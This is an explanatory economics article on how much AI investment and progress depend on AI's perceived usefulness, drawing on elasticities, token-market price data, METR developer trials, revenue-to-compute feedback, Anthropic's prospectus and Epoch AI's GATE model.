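# How far AI investment and progress depend on the perceived usefulness of AI

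## What does it mean for AI development to depend on perceived usefulness?

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) takes a great deal of money, much of it for specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of this infrastructure. The total was $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026, though some of it pays for ordinary warehouses and offices. The companies spend this much because they expect somebody to pay for what AI does.

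AI development depends on perceived usefulness to the extent that less money and fewer researchers would go into it, and AI would then improve more slowly, if AI systems became less useful or people came to believe they had. Hardly anyone would deny that there is some effect, since a technology that nobody wants attracts no funding, but people disagree about how large it is.

Investors care about the size of this dependence because it indicates how fragile the boom is. In October 2026, *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reported that financiers had begun to doubt openly whether the spending can pay off. A day later, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) described a debate on Wall Street over whether the latest bubble warnings were another false alarm. In July, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had reported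 in *AI and the global economy* (2026) that debt was funding a growing share of the investment while the productivity gains remained uncertain.

People who want AI development to slow down have a different reason to ask this question. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed a general decline in AI funding as one thing that would slow progress. Grace also complained that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero, including the economic incentive to build AI, as if it were unlimited. Anything that makes AI less useful, or less well regarded, would slow its development if funding responds strongly to usefulness, but only slightly if funding barely responds.

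### Elasticity

Economists measure responses of this kind with an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the standard formula. For an outcome Y that depends on X,

elasticity of Y to X = (% change in Y) ÷ (% change in X) = (dY/dX) × (X/Y)

with everything else that affects Y held fixed. The second form is the exact one, for very small changes. Because both changes are percentages, the units drop out, and one can compare dollars with chips or hours of work.

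Cigarettes are a well-studied example. According to *The Impact of Tax and Price on the Demand for Tobacco Products*, a chapter in a US National Cancer Institute monograph, estimates of price elasticity for rich countries cluster around −0.4, which means that a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%. For usefulness and investment, we would expect a positive number, since the two should rise and fall together.

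It is hard to measure how far AI development depends on perceived usefulness, because the usefulness of AI, interest rates, chip supply and government policy all change at once. Economists studying smoking had a similar problem, since they had to separate the effect of rising cigarette prices from the effect of people learning, in the same decades, that smoking kills.

### Whose usefulness, and when

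Practical usefulness is how much an AI system helps its users in real work, after subtracting what they lose to errors, checking and restrictions. For example, if an assistant saves an office worker 60 minutes a day but creates 20 minutes of checking, the net gain is 40 minutes. If a new kind of error raises the checking to 24 minutes, the net gain falls by 10%, to 36 minutes, even though the system produces as much text as before.

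Perceived usefulness is what buyers, investors or workers believe about the gain from using AI. The term comes from Fred Davis's 1989 model of why people adopt technology, in which the belief that a system will help with one's job is a cause of using it. TheoryHub's *Technology Acceptance Model* traces the idea to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that people act when they expect a good outcome. Customers buy AI and investors fund it based on these beliefs, so an unfounded scare can cut spending sharply, while a fall in practical usefulness won't affect spending until people notice it.

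Perceived usefulness can also be hard to separate from usefulness in practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first found that experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. When METR tried again with newer tools, many more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR concluded that the new data were unreliable. Their refusal is good evidence of how useful they think AI is, but it doesn't show how much time AI saves them.

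Timing matters as well, because a data centre ordered today will earn its money years from now. Wachter and Wachter's model of investment keeps present and expected usefulness apart. In its simplest version, the stock of AI capital that a profit-maximising firm wants is

K = z × [αΩ ÷ (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)), where Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

Here z is the present productivity of AI, p is the probability that a boom will soon multiply that productivity by e^ξ, α is capital's share in production, r is the return that investors require, and δ is the rate at which capital loses value. A 10% fall in z, with the rest unchanged, lowers the desired capital stock by 10%. Wachter and Wachter put the size of a boom at a factor of about 2.7 and its annual probability at 50% for a two-year window. If α is one third, a common textbook value, the firm then wants 78% more capital than it would with no boom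 in prospect. If that prospect disappears, the desired stock falls by 44%, even though the AI already in use works as well as before.

### From usefulness to progress in four links

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that if the huge investments in AI fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply. The computing power used to train new models would then grow far more slowly, and further gains would have to come more from better methods. This argument has four links, which can be examined separately.

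Usefulness affects expected revenue, because customers who get less from AI will pay less for it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers pay for most of their work with outside investors' money rather than current sales, so investment depends on the revenue that investors expect. The investment then has to buy real inputs, and those inputs have to produce progress.

The main inputs to AI development are researchers, data and computing power ("compute"). Training sets a model's internal parameters by running enormous amounts of data through it. Researchers also need compute for experiments, mostly trial runs that test a new method before it is used in a full-scale model. The compute used for training and experiments is called research compute. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It is the part that customers pay for, and it can occupy chips that might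 otherwise be used for research, though developers increasingly use inference for research too, by having AI agents write code. Progress comes partly from more compute and partly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

The numbers below are illustrative. None of them comes from data.

| Link | Elasticity | Result of a 10% fall in usefulness |
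|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to expected revenue | 1.0 | Expected revenue falls 10% |
| Expected revenue to investment | 0.5 | Investment falls 5% |
| Investment to real inputs | 0.8 | Inputs fall 4% |
| Inputs to progress | left open | Progress slows by an unknown amount |

An elasticity of 0.5 for investment could describe companies that have other income, or that fear falling behind a rival more than a poor return. The 0.8 is below 1 because input prices fall when spending falls. Cunningham and colleagues note that growth in real research effort equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices. If the industry spends 5% less, and chips and salaries become 1% cheaper as a result, it buys about 4% less research effort.

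Elasticities along a chain multiply, so the elasticity of inputs to usefulness is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A 10% fall in usefulness therefore lowers inputs by about 4%. Multiplying the percentage change by the elasticity is less accurate for large changes. With a constant elasticity of 0.4, halving usefulness lowers inputs by 24%, not 20%. How much progress slows also depends on the elasticity of progress to inputs, which is a separate and difficult question.

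Because the effects at each step are multiplied together, a sceptic needs to find only one step where money hardly responds. Replacing the 0.5 with 0.1 and leaving the other values unchanged lowers the product to 0.08, so a 10% fall in usefulness reduces inputs by less than 1%. Anyone arguing for a large effect has to show that money responds at every step. However, usefulness may affect inputs by more than one route. Cunningham and colleagues' rule for that case is to multiply along each route and then add the results, some of which may be negative, as when lost customers free up chips for research.

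Cunningham and colleagues also separate broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy, from narrow ones that help with AI research itself. An AI system could disappoint accountants and lawyers but still be very useful to the people building its successor. The four links start from usefulness to paying customers, so they leave out usefulness for AI research.

### Four distinctions

The size of the response to a change usually depends on how much time has passed. Several of the tobacco studies that allow for addiction find larger elasticities in the long run than in the short run, since habits take time to break. In AI, contracts cause a similar delay. Wachter and Wachter report that by March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with start dates spread over its fiscal years 2026 to 2031. Bad news about AI this year would leave most of those commitments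 in place. Existing equipment also limits the short-run effect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and planned to buy 50,000 more, but cuts the order by 10%. It ends up with 145,000 chips instead of 150,000, only about 3% fewer. The effect grows in the longer run, as leases expire and the smaller orders add up. Slower progress also makes the next generation of products less useful than it would have been, which in turn weakens investment.

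One company can lose many of its customers while its industry loses few. InterVISTAS's *Estimating air travel demand elasticities* lists price elasticities between −1.24 and −2.34 for individual US carriers, against −0.6 to −1.8 for whole routes or markets. A passenger who finds one airline too expensive can fly with another, but when every fare rises, passengers can only pay, take the train or stay at home. AI models face the same kind of competition. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models on a marketplace where buyers can switch very easily. A typical leading model lost 96% of its share of revenue within a year, mostly to newer models from other firms, while total revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold. If one chatbot gets worse, its developer may lose its funding, but the money may go to a competitor. For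 AI development as a whole, the elasticity that matters is how much investment changes when AI in general becomes less useful.

People also tend to confuse a one-off drop in the level of investment with a lower rate of growth. If inputs had been growing by 50% a year, the 4% fall from the table, followed by a return to that growth rate, would leave them 4% below the old path for good, or about five weeks behind schedule. If disappointment instead lowered the growth rate from 50% to 40% a year, inputs would be only 7% below the old path after one year, but 29% below after five years and 50% below after ten. So "investment would fall by 4%" could describe a brief delay or the first several months of a serious slowdown.

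Finally, a rise in usefulness and an equal fall need not have effects of equal size. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan illustrate this with a standard model of the US economy in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026). Households and firms in the model receive news that productivity will be much higher in a year (a "news shock"), and firms raise investment modestly to prepare. If the improvement does not come, investment growth drops abruptly. Physical limits can also create a difference. When demand for AI jumps, companies can expand only as fast as they can get chips and power connections, but they can cancel orders without waiting for either. Long leases, however, slow the fall. Because the current boom has so far consisted mostly of good years, an elasticity estimated from it may be a poor guide to a slump.

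## Do customers spend less when AI is less useful?

Customers pay for AI because it is useful to them, so they would probably spend less if it became less useful. So far they have only had reason to spend more. Most of the money for leading models goes to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, adds up the two companies' annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026.

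One explanation, from You and Bye, is that revenue jumps when a product becomes good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and annualised revenue passed $1 billion during 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. The second jump came in late 2025, when coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became reliable enough for many programmers to hand over real work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. If this explanation is right, small improvements have little effect on spending until one of them makes a new use practical. Small declines in usefulness would presumably also have little effect until one made an existing use impractical, but no decline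 has yet tested this.

The other possible cause is diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology to people who could already have benefited from it. You and Bye think both causes have mattered, and they expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving tomorrow. Diffusion can therefore hide the effect of AI becoming less useful. Suppose new customers alone would double revenue next year, but AI gets worse and everyone spends 10% less than they would have. Revenue still rises by 80%, and someone who looks only at the total could conclude that usefulness hardly matters.

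The revenue figures are also rough. When customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its share of the sale, while Anthropic counts the full price. When sales grow this fast, annualised revenue is also well above the money received over the past year. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research group Exponential View that the generative AI industry had reached annualised revenue of $175 billion by June 2026. In *Full Transcript*, an interview published by excessreturnspod, Exponential View's founder, Azeem Azhar, put actual spending outside China over the previous twelve months at about $110 billion.

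### Evidence from prices

No one has tested how much less customers would spend if AI got worse across the whole market. But prices do vary, and paying more for the same result is much like getting a worse result for the same money. Estimates of how demand responds to price are therefore the closest available evidence.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies two places where businesses buy access to language models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long.

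A plain comparison of prices and sales would mislead, since better models both cost more and sell more. Demirer and colleagues got around this by using OpenRouter's data on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so that many companies can host the same model and charge different prices for it. In simplified form, they estimated

log Q = β × log P + (effects of speed, delay and maximum text length) + (effect of the model on that day) + (usual sales of that model by that provider)

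Here Q is the number of tokens of one model that one provider sells in a day, P is the provider's price, and β is the price elasticity. The last two terms control for anything that affects every host of a model on the same day and for any lasting advantage one host has over another, so β measures how a provider's sales change when its price changes relative to other hosts of the same model. The elasticity was −0.55 without those two terms and −1.11 with them. The second figure means that a provider that raises its price by 1% sells about 1.1% fewer tokens.

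That estimate is weak evidence about the whole market. Its standard error is 0.22, so the data are consistent with values from about −0.7 to −1.5. OpenRouter's own software picks the provider for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from the software rather than the customers. The biggest problem is that these customers can switch to another seller, just as passengers can switch airlines, so Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use changes by a smaller percentage than price.

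Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a revised version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It uses data only from OpenRouter, and its abstract gives no elasticity. The −1.11 estimate therefore rests on the working paper, which labels its elasticities preliminary.

### Lower quality as a higher price

Let p be the price of a token and q the amount of useful output that a customer gets from it. Useful output then costs p/q per unit. If the demand for useful output has a constant price elasticity, written here as a positive number ε, then

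total spending = A × (p/q)^(1−ε)

where A stands for the size of the market. A fall in quality makes each unit dearer, which raises spending, and leads customers to buy fewer units, which lowers it. When ε is exactly 1 the two effects cancel.

If ε is 1.1 and quality falls by 10%, each unit of useful output costs about 11% more (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Customers buy about 11% less of it, so total spending falls by only about 1%. The elasticity of spending with respect to quality is ε − 1, or 0.1. The illustrative chain in the previous section used 1.0 for this link. With 0.1 instead and everything else unchanged, a 10% fall in usefulness would lower the inputs to AI development by 0.4% rather than 4%.

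The result is very sensitive to ε, and below 1 it changes sign:

| Price elasticity (ε) | Spending after quality falls 10% | Spending after quality halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 5% | up 41% |
| 0.7 | up 3% | up 23% |
| 1.1 | down 1% | down 7% |
| 1.5 | down 5% | down 29% |

Customers may spend more on AI when it is less useful, just as drivers whose cars burn more fuel per mile spend more on fuel even though they drive a little less. If a company's coding agent fails more often, the company may run it again, and the AI developer charges for every attempt.

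There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this calculation. The price estimates come from day-to-day changes, while businesses take months or years to decide how much of their work to build around AI. Demirer and colleagues note that use has grown enormously as prices have fallen from year to year, and that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell about a thousandfold in two years. The long-run elasticity could therefore be well above 1.

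The formula also assumes that customers can make up for lower quality by buying more. They can if they can easily tell when an attempt has failed, but not if a person has to check every answer, because the work of checking can cancel out the whole gain.

Suppose a programmer needs three hours to do a task by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends one hour giving instructions and reviewing the result, then does the task by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, the expected total is 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 hours, a saving of 12 minutes. If the success rate falls by a tenth, to 36%, the saving shrinks to about 5 minutes. At a success rate of one in three, the agent saves no time and isn't worth using even if it is free. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a fall of a tenth reduces the saving only from 102 minutes to 86.

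A modest loss of quality can end the uses of AI that were barely worth paying for while hardly affecting the most valuable ones. The effect on total spending depends on how much of today's revenue comes from those barely worthwhile uses, which nobody has measured. If coding agents did become worth their price in late 2025, a lot of revenue may still have come from barely worthwhile uses in early 2026. Models have improved since then, so much of that work should now be worth clearly more than it costs.

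### New customers or other companies' customers

Buyers react much more strongly when a single model falls behind the others. Using OpenRouter traffic and scores on standard tests, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the traffic at the same price. The average capability of paid models in use rises by roughly that much in a year, which largely accounts for the 96% yearly loss of revenue share mentioned in the previous section.

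Customers' responses differ widely between uses. In the data up to May 2025, the same advantage increased a model's share about twentyfold in programming but less than twofold in trivia. A coding agent fails if its model is weak, whereas a quiz doesn't need the best model. A general loss of capability would therefore probably reduce revenue from programming most, though these estimates show only which model people choose, not whether they would stop using AI.

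The effect of a better model on total spending depends on whether it attracts new use or takes use from other models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked at daily use on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell and use of competitors' models changed little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Its use grew quickly with no visible drop in use of similar models, which Fradkin interpreted as growth of the market.

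The third release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also seemed to bring new use, although developers could then get only a free version with tight limits. Demirer and colleagues later studied the full release and found that demand for two competing models, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, levelled off as demand for Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. Of the major releases they checked, only xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 coincided with an unusual jump in total use of OpenRouter.

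Case studies like these can easily mislead. If a large app joins OpenRouter in the week of a release, its traffic looks like market growth, and users who seem new may have come from a service outside OpenRouter. Still, most single releases seem to add little to a market that is growing quickly anyway. The leading models also change quickly. The ten most popular in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic that month, and none of them had existed in February.

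Price differences are another reason to distinguish use from spending. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same test scores, which only their developers and chosen partners can offer. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of the traffic in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Most buyers were paying about eight times as much for something the tests don't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models may be better in ways that matter at work, or that buyers may value open ones less because of concerns about reputation, privacy or support, rightly or wrongly. If buyers changed their minds about this, a company could switch to open-weight models, cut its bill by 87% and use AI just as much. Closed developers' revenue can therefore fall without AI becoming less useful.

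### Do users know how useful AI is?

The clearest evidence that buyers' beliefs about AI can be badly wrong is METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

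Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers had forecast 38%.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025, and the programmers knew their own code so well that an assistant had unusually little to add. Their misjudgement is more relevant here, because they had just done the work themselves and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People who overrate AI by that much may keep paying for it after it gets worse.

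METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

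More recent figures are mostly self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. This gap is probably partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that the project doesn't need.

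Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

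### What firms say they get for their money

A programmer can enjoy using AI without the employer earning anything from it, so a firm's returns from AI are a better guide to its future AI budget than its employees' satisfaction, but they are harder to measure. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of company data, warns that some datasets record firms' use of AI while others record what investors think of it, and that the choice of dataset can change a study's conclusion.

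Many firms are evidently paying for benefits from AI that they haven't seen yet. In October 2026, the research company Gartner surveyed 2,002 chief information officers, and only 13% reported significant or transformative value from AI, although 81% said that it had sped up decisions (Blake, 2026, *Enterprise AI Costs Cut Programs at 89% of Firms*). Yet the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026.

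By July 2026, employers were pulling back on AI because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to O'Brien's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026). That spring, technology executives had been praising "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as much AI as possible. At Uber, a senior executive saw no clear productivity gain to match the expense, and the company soon limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). Meta and AT&T set limits too, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026).

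Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reported that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. This figure needs some care because the survey came from Cloudera, which sells data and AI software to businesses, and because "redesigned" could mean no more than a switch to a cheaper model.

Companies looked at their bills in these months and decided that they were getting too little for the money, although AI had not become worse. This is about the closest thing on record to a fall in perceived usefulness. Total revenue still rose. You and Bye estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in three months to around $55 billion at the end of March, then took about four months to double again. They warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to read much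 into the change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, also noted slower growth at Anthropic in the third quarter and expected it to pick up again in the fourth.

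## How does income from AI turn into further development?

Income from AI speeds up its development only if developers spend it on computing power and research. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), describes this as a loop. A better model makes better products, more people pay for them, and the revenue buys more computing power, which is used to produce the next model. Developers often measure computing power by the electricity it draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years.

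Friar takes the matching growth in compute and revenue as a sign that compute limits revenue, and believes that OpenAI would have won customers faster if it had owned more compute. But the figures would look the same if revenue limited compute, or if better methods drove both. Three years in which everything roughly tripled aren't enough to show which explanation is right. If Friar is right and OpenAI was turning business away, a small loss of usefulness might at first reduce only the demand it couldn't meet.

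The loop also magnifies any initial gain or loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% fall in revenue lowers compute by 0.5%, that 1% less compute makes the next models 0.4% less useful than they would have been, and that revenue falls in proportion to usefulness. Each loss of revenue then causes a further loss 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.2 times as large. A 10% loss leads to a further loss of 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 10% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%. If revenue barely responds to usefulness, as some of the price evidence suggests, the extra loss almost disappears. Each round also takes as long as building data centres and training models, so the second loss may come years after the first.

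### Cash and signal

Revenue funds development in two ways. Developers can spend it on compute and researchers (the cash channel), and it is also evidence that persuades lenders, shareholders and suppliers to put up their own money (the signal channel).

Revenue alone could not have paid for growth at this speed. OpenAI would need another 3.8 gigawatts to triple its capacity again, from 1.9 to 5.7. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, so the new capacity would cost about $167 billion, or eight years of revenue at the 2025 rate. OpenAI mostly rents its capacity, which spreads the cost over many years, but the landlord then has to find the money and believe that OpenAI will be able to pay.

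Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, shows both channels in detail. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its operations still brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, a figure that doesn't count the part of staff pay given in shares. So customers, not investors, were covering Anthropic's research compute, contrary to the general pattern that Cunningham and colleagues describe. As recently as the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08.

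However, the margin is thin. Adjusted operating income for the half-year was $1.62 billion, about a tenth of revenue. If revenue had been 10% lower and costs the same, that income would have disappeared.

Anthropic raised far more through the signal channel. It raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026 and a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the latter according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October, before the share sale, and still had $131 billion on hand.

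Anthropic needs the money for compute it has already promised to buy. Estimates of the total range from at least $475 billion to roughly $800 billion, depending on which leases and equipment are included. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Its customers have promised much less. Kahn reports about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, and many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice.

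Suppliers sign such contracts because they expect Anthropic's revenue to keep growing, and some help finance the purchases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic, buy from it and compete with it. Because of these ties, and because Anthropic spends much of the money with them, they may keep lending after a lender with no other stake would have stopped.

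### Start-ups and large firms

OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on the signal channel because they have no older business to draw on. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI research with income from advertising, shopping and software, even if AI itself earns little for years.

That protection has limits. In an essay on OpenAI's revenue targets, Epoch AI notes that fierce competition in the technology giants' core businesses might force them to cut AI investment. If the competition comes from chatbots, less useful chatbots could take less advertising from Google and leave it with more to spend on AI.

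The large firms also depend on the start-ups' prospects. According to Kahn, Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Amazon records a data centre it builds for Anthropic as capital expenditure, but the decision to build it depends partly on a forecast of what Anthropic's customers will pay.

The essay on OpenAI's targets, from late 2025, considers what happens when such a forecast fails. OpenAI was then projecting that its revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI found no US company in the past fifty years that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. OpenAI's deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied spending of about $1.3 trillion within a decade, some of which would presumably come from revenue or from debt raised against it. If revenue fell short,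 OpenAI would at least have to build less. Companies that had borrowed based on its plans could be in worse trouble, because their debts would fall due on fixed dates even if the revenue was only late. Epoch AI does not know how much slack these arrangements have.

### A model in which only expectations count

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), a mathematical model of the whole loop. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules.

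The AI development module turns spending into "effective compute", which is the amount of calculation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Research spending improves both chips and algorithms. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more productive, but a better chip design only helps with chips bought afterwards.

The automation module turns effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. Leaving aside the gains from letting a model run for longer, the rule is

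f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(T ÷ C₀)

Here C is the effective compute used to train the largest model, f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, C₀ is the level of compute at which further automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. Because of the logarithms, every tenfold increase in compute between C₀ and T automates the same additional share of tasks.

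The macroeconomic module then calculates the world's output from human workers, "digital workers" and physical capital. The tasks that AI cannot do limit how much the automated tasks add to output, so partial automation is worth much less than full automation.

An imaginary planner runs this economy. At each moment the planner divides output between consumption and investment in compute, chip research, algorithm research and ordinary capital, so as to give a typical household the greatest total benefit from consumption, with later benefits counting for less. The planner knows how much automation each path of investment will bring. What prevents the planner from building everything at once is an adjustment cost, which makes fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. For ordinary capital, the formula is

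cost = I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

where I is the capital added in a year, K is the existing stock and a sets how severe the penalty is. If K is 100 and a is 2, adding 20 costs 24, but adding 40 costs 56. Compute has a similar penalty.

GATE has no separate mechanism by which income from AI funds further development. Its planner can draw on the whole world's output and needs no lender, so AI's present income hardly matters. In Epoch AI's introduction to *GATE* (2025), the planner invests heavily before AI has generated much value because it anticipates later gains from automating work.

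With its default settings, the model's optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. That is more than sixty times what the five largest builders of data centres spent that year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that the world pays workers around $50 trillion a year, so even a small speed-up in automating their work justifies an enormous investment. Epoch AI itself has since called the $25 trillion figure dubious. The same settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho think extremely unlikely.

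### Adding doubt to the model

One possible reason real investors spend so much less is that they don't know how far automation will go. GATE has an optional feature that models this uncertainty. The planner starts with several possible automation curves and gives each a probability. The curves all follow the same path at first, but some flatten out at a ceiling, such as 30% of tasks, while one continues to full automation. When a larger model automates more than a ceiling allows, the planner discards the curve with that ceiling and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

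Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to a ceiling of 30%, a 20% chance to a ceiling of 60%, and a 30% chance to full automation. While AI automates less than 30% of tasks, its results won't change these beliefs, because all three curves predict the same results. Once it passes 30%, the 30% ceiling is ruled out. The chance of a 60% ceiling rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40%, and the chance of full automation rises to 60%.

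Potlogea and Ho ran the model with a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and assumed that investors capture only part of the benefit of research. Initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The assumption about research had barely changed investment on its own, so doubt about automation accounted for most of the drop. If we very crudely treat this as a halving of expected usefulness, the elasticity of investment with respect to expected usefulness is about 0.7. This is one of the few numbers available for this link, but the model it comes from gets the level of investment wildly wrong.

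Even 15% of world output is around $16 trillion, so this kind of doubt explains only a small part of the gap. Potlogea and Ho mention other possible reasons, including future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the cost of robots for physical work, and a dislike of risks that nobody can quantify. They say they cannot identify the main reason, but they still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

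A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that real developers have to raise the money. No bank will lend trillions against wages that AI might eventually replace, however large the gain. If financing limits investment, evidence of present revenue should matter much more in reality than in GATE. But investors may simply think the gain is smaller or less likely than the model assumes, and we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

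GATE is also badly suited to studying what happens when AI falls short of expectations. In its simulations, the true curve always leads to full automation, so the planner's doubts can only fade. A version in which automation stopped at 30% would be more relevant here.

### Building in steps

In a separate 2025 essay, Epoch AI bases its argument on how investors behave. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI argues that investors will instead expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, releasing products and seeing what these earn before deciding on the next step. This partly matches Friar's account of OpenAI, in which the company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals" but also has to reserve compute years in advance.

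Each step up in compute takes longer than the one before because it requires things that are slower to build. Epoch AI estimates the lead time from planning a project to releasing the resulting model as follows.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
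| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

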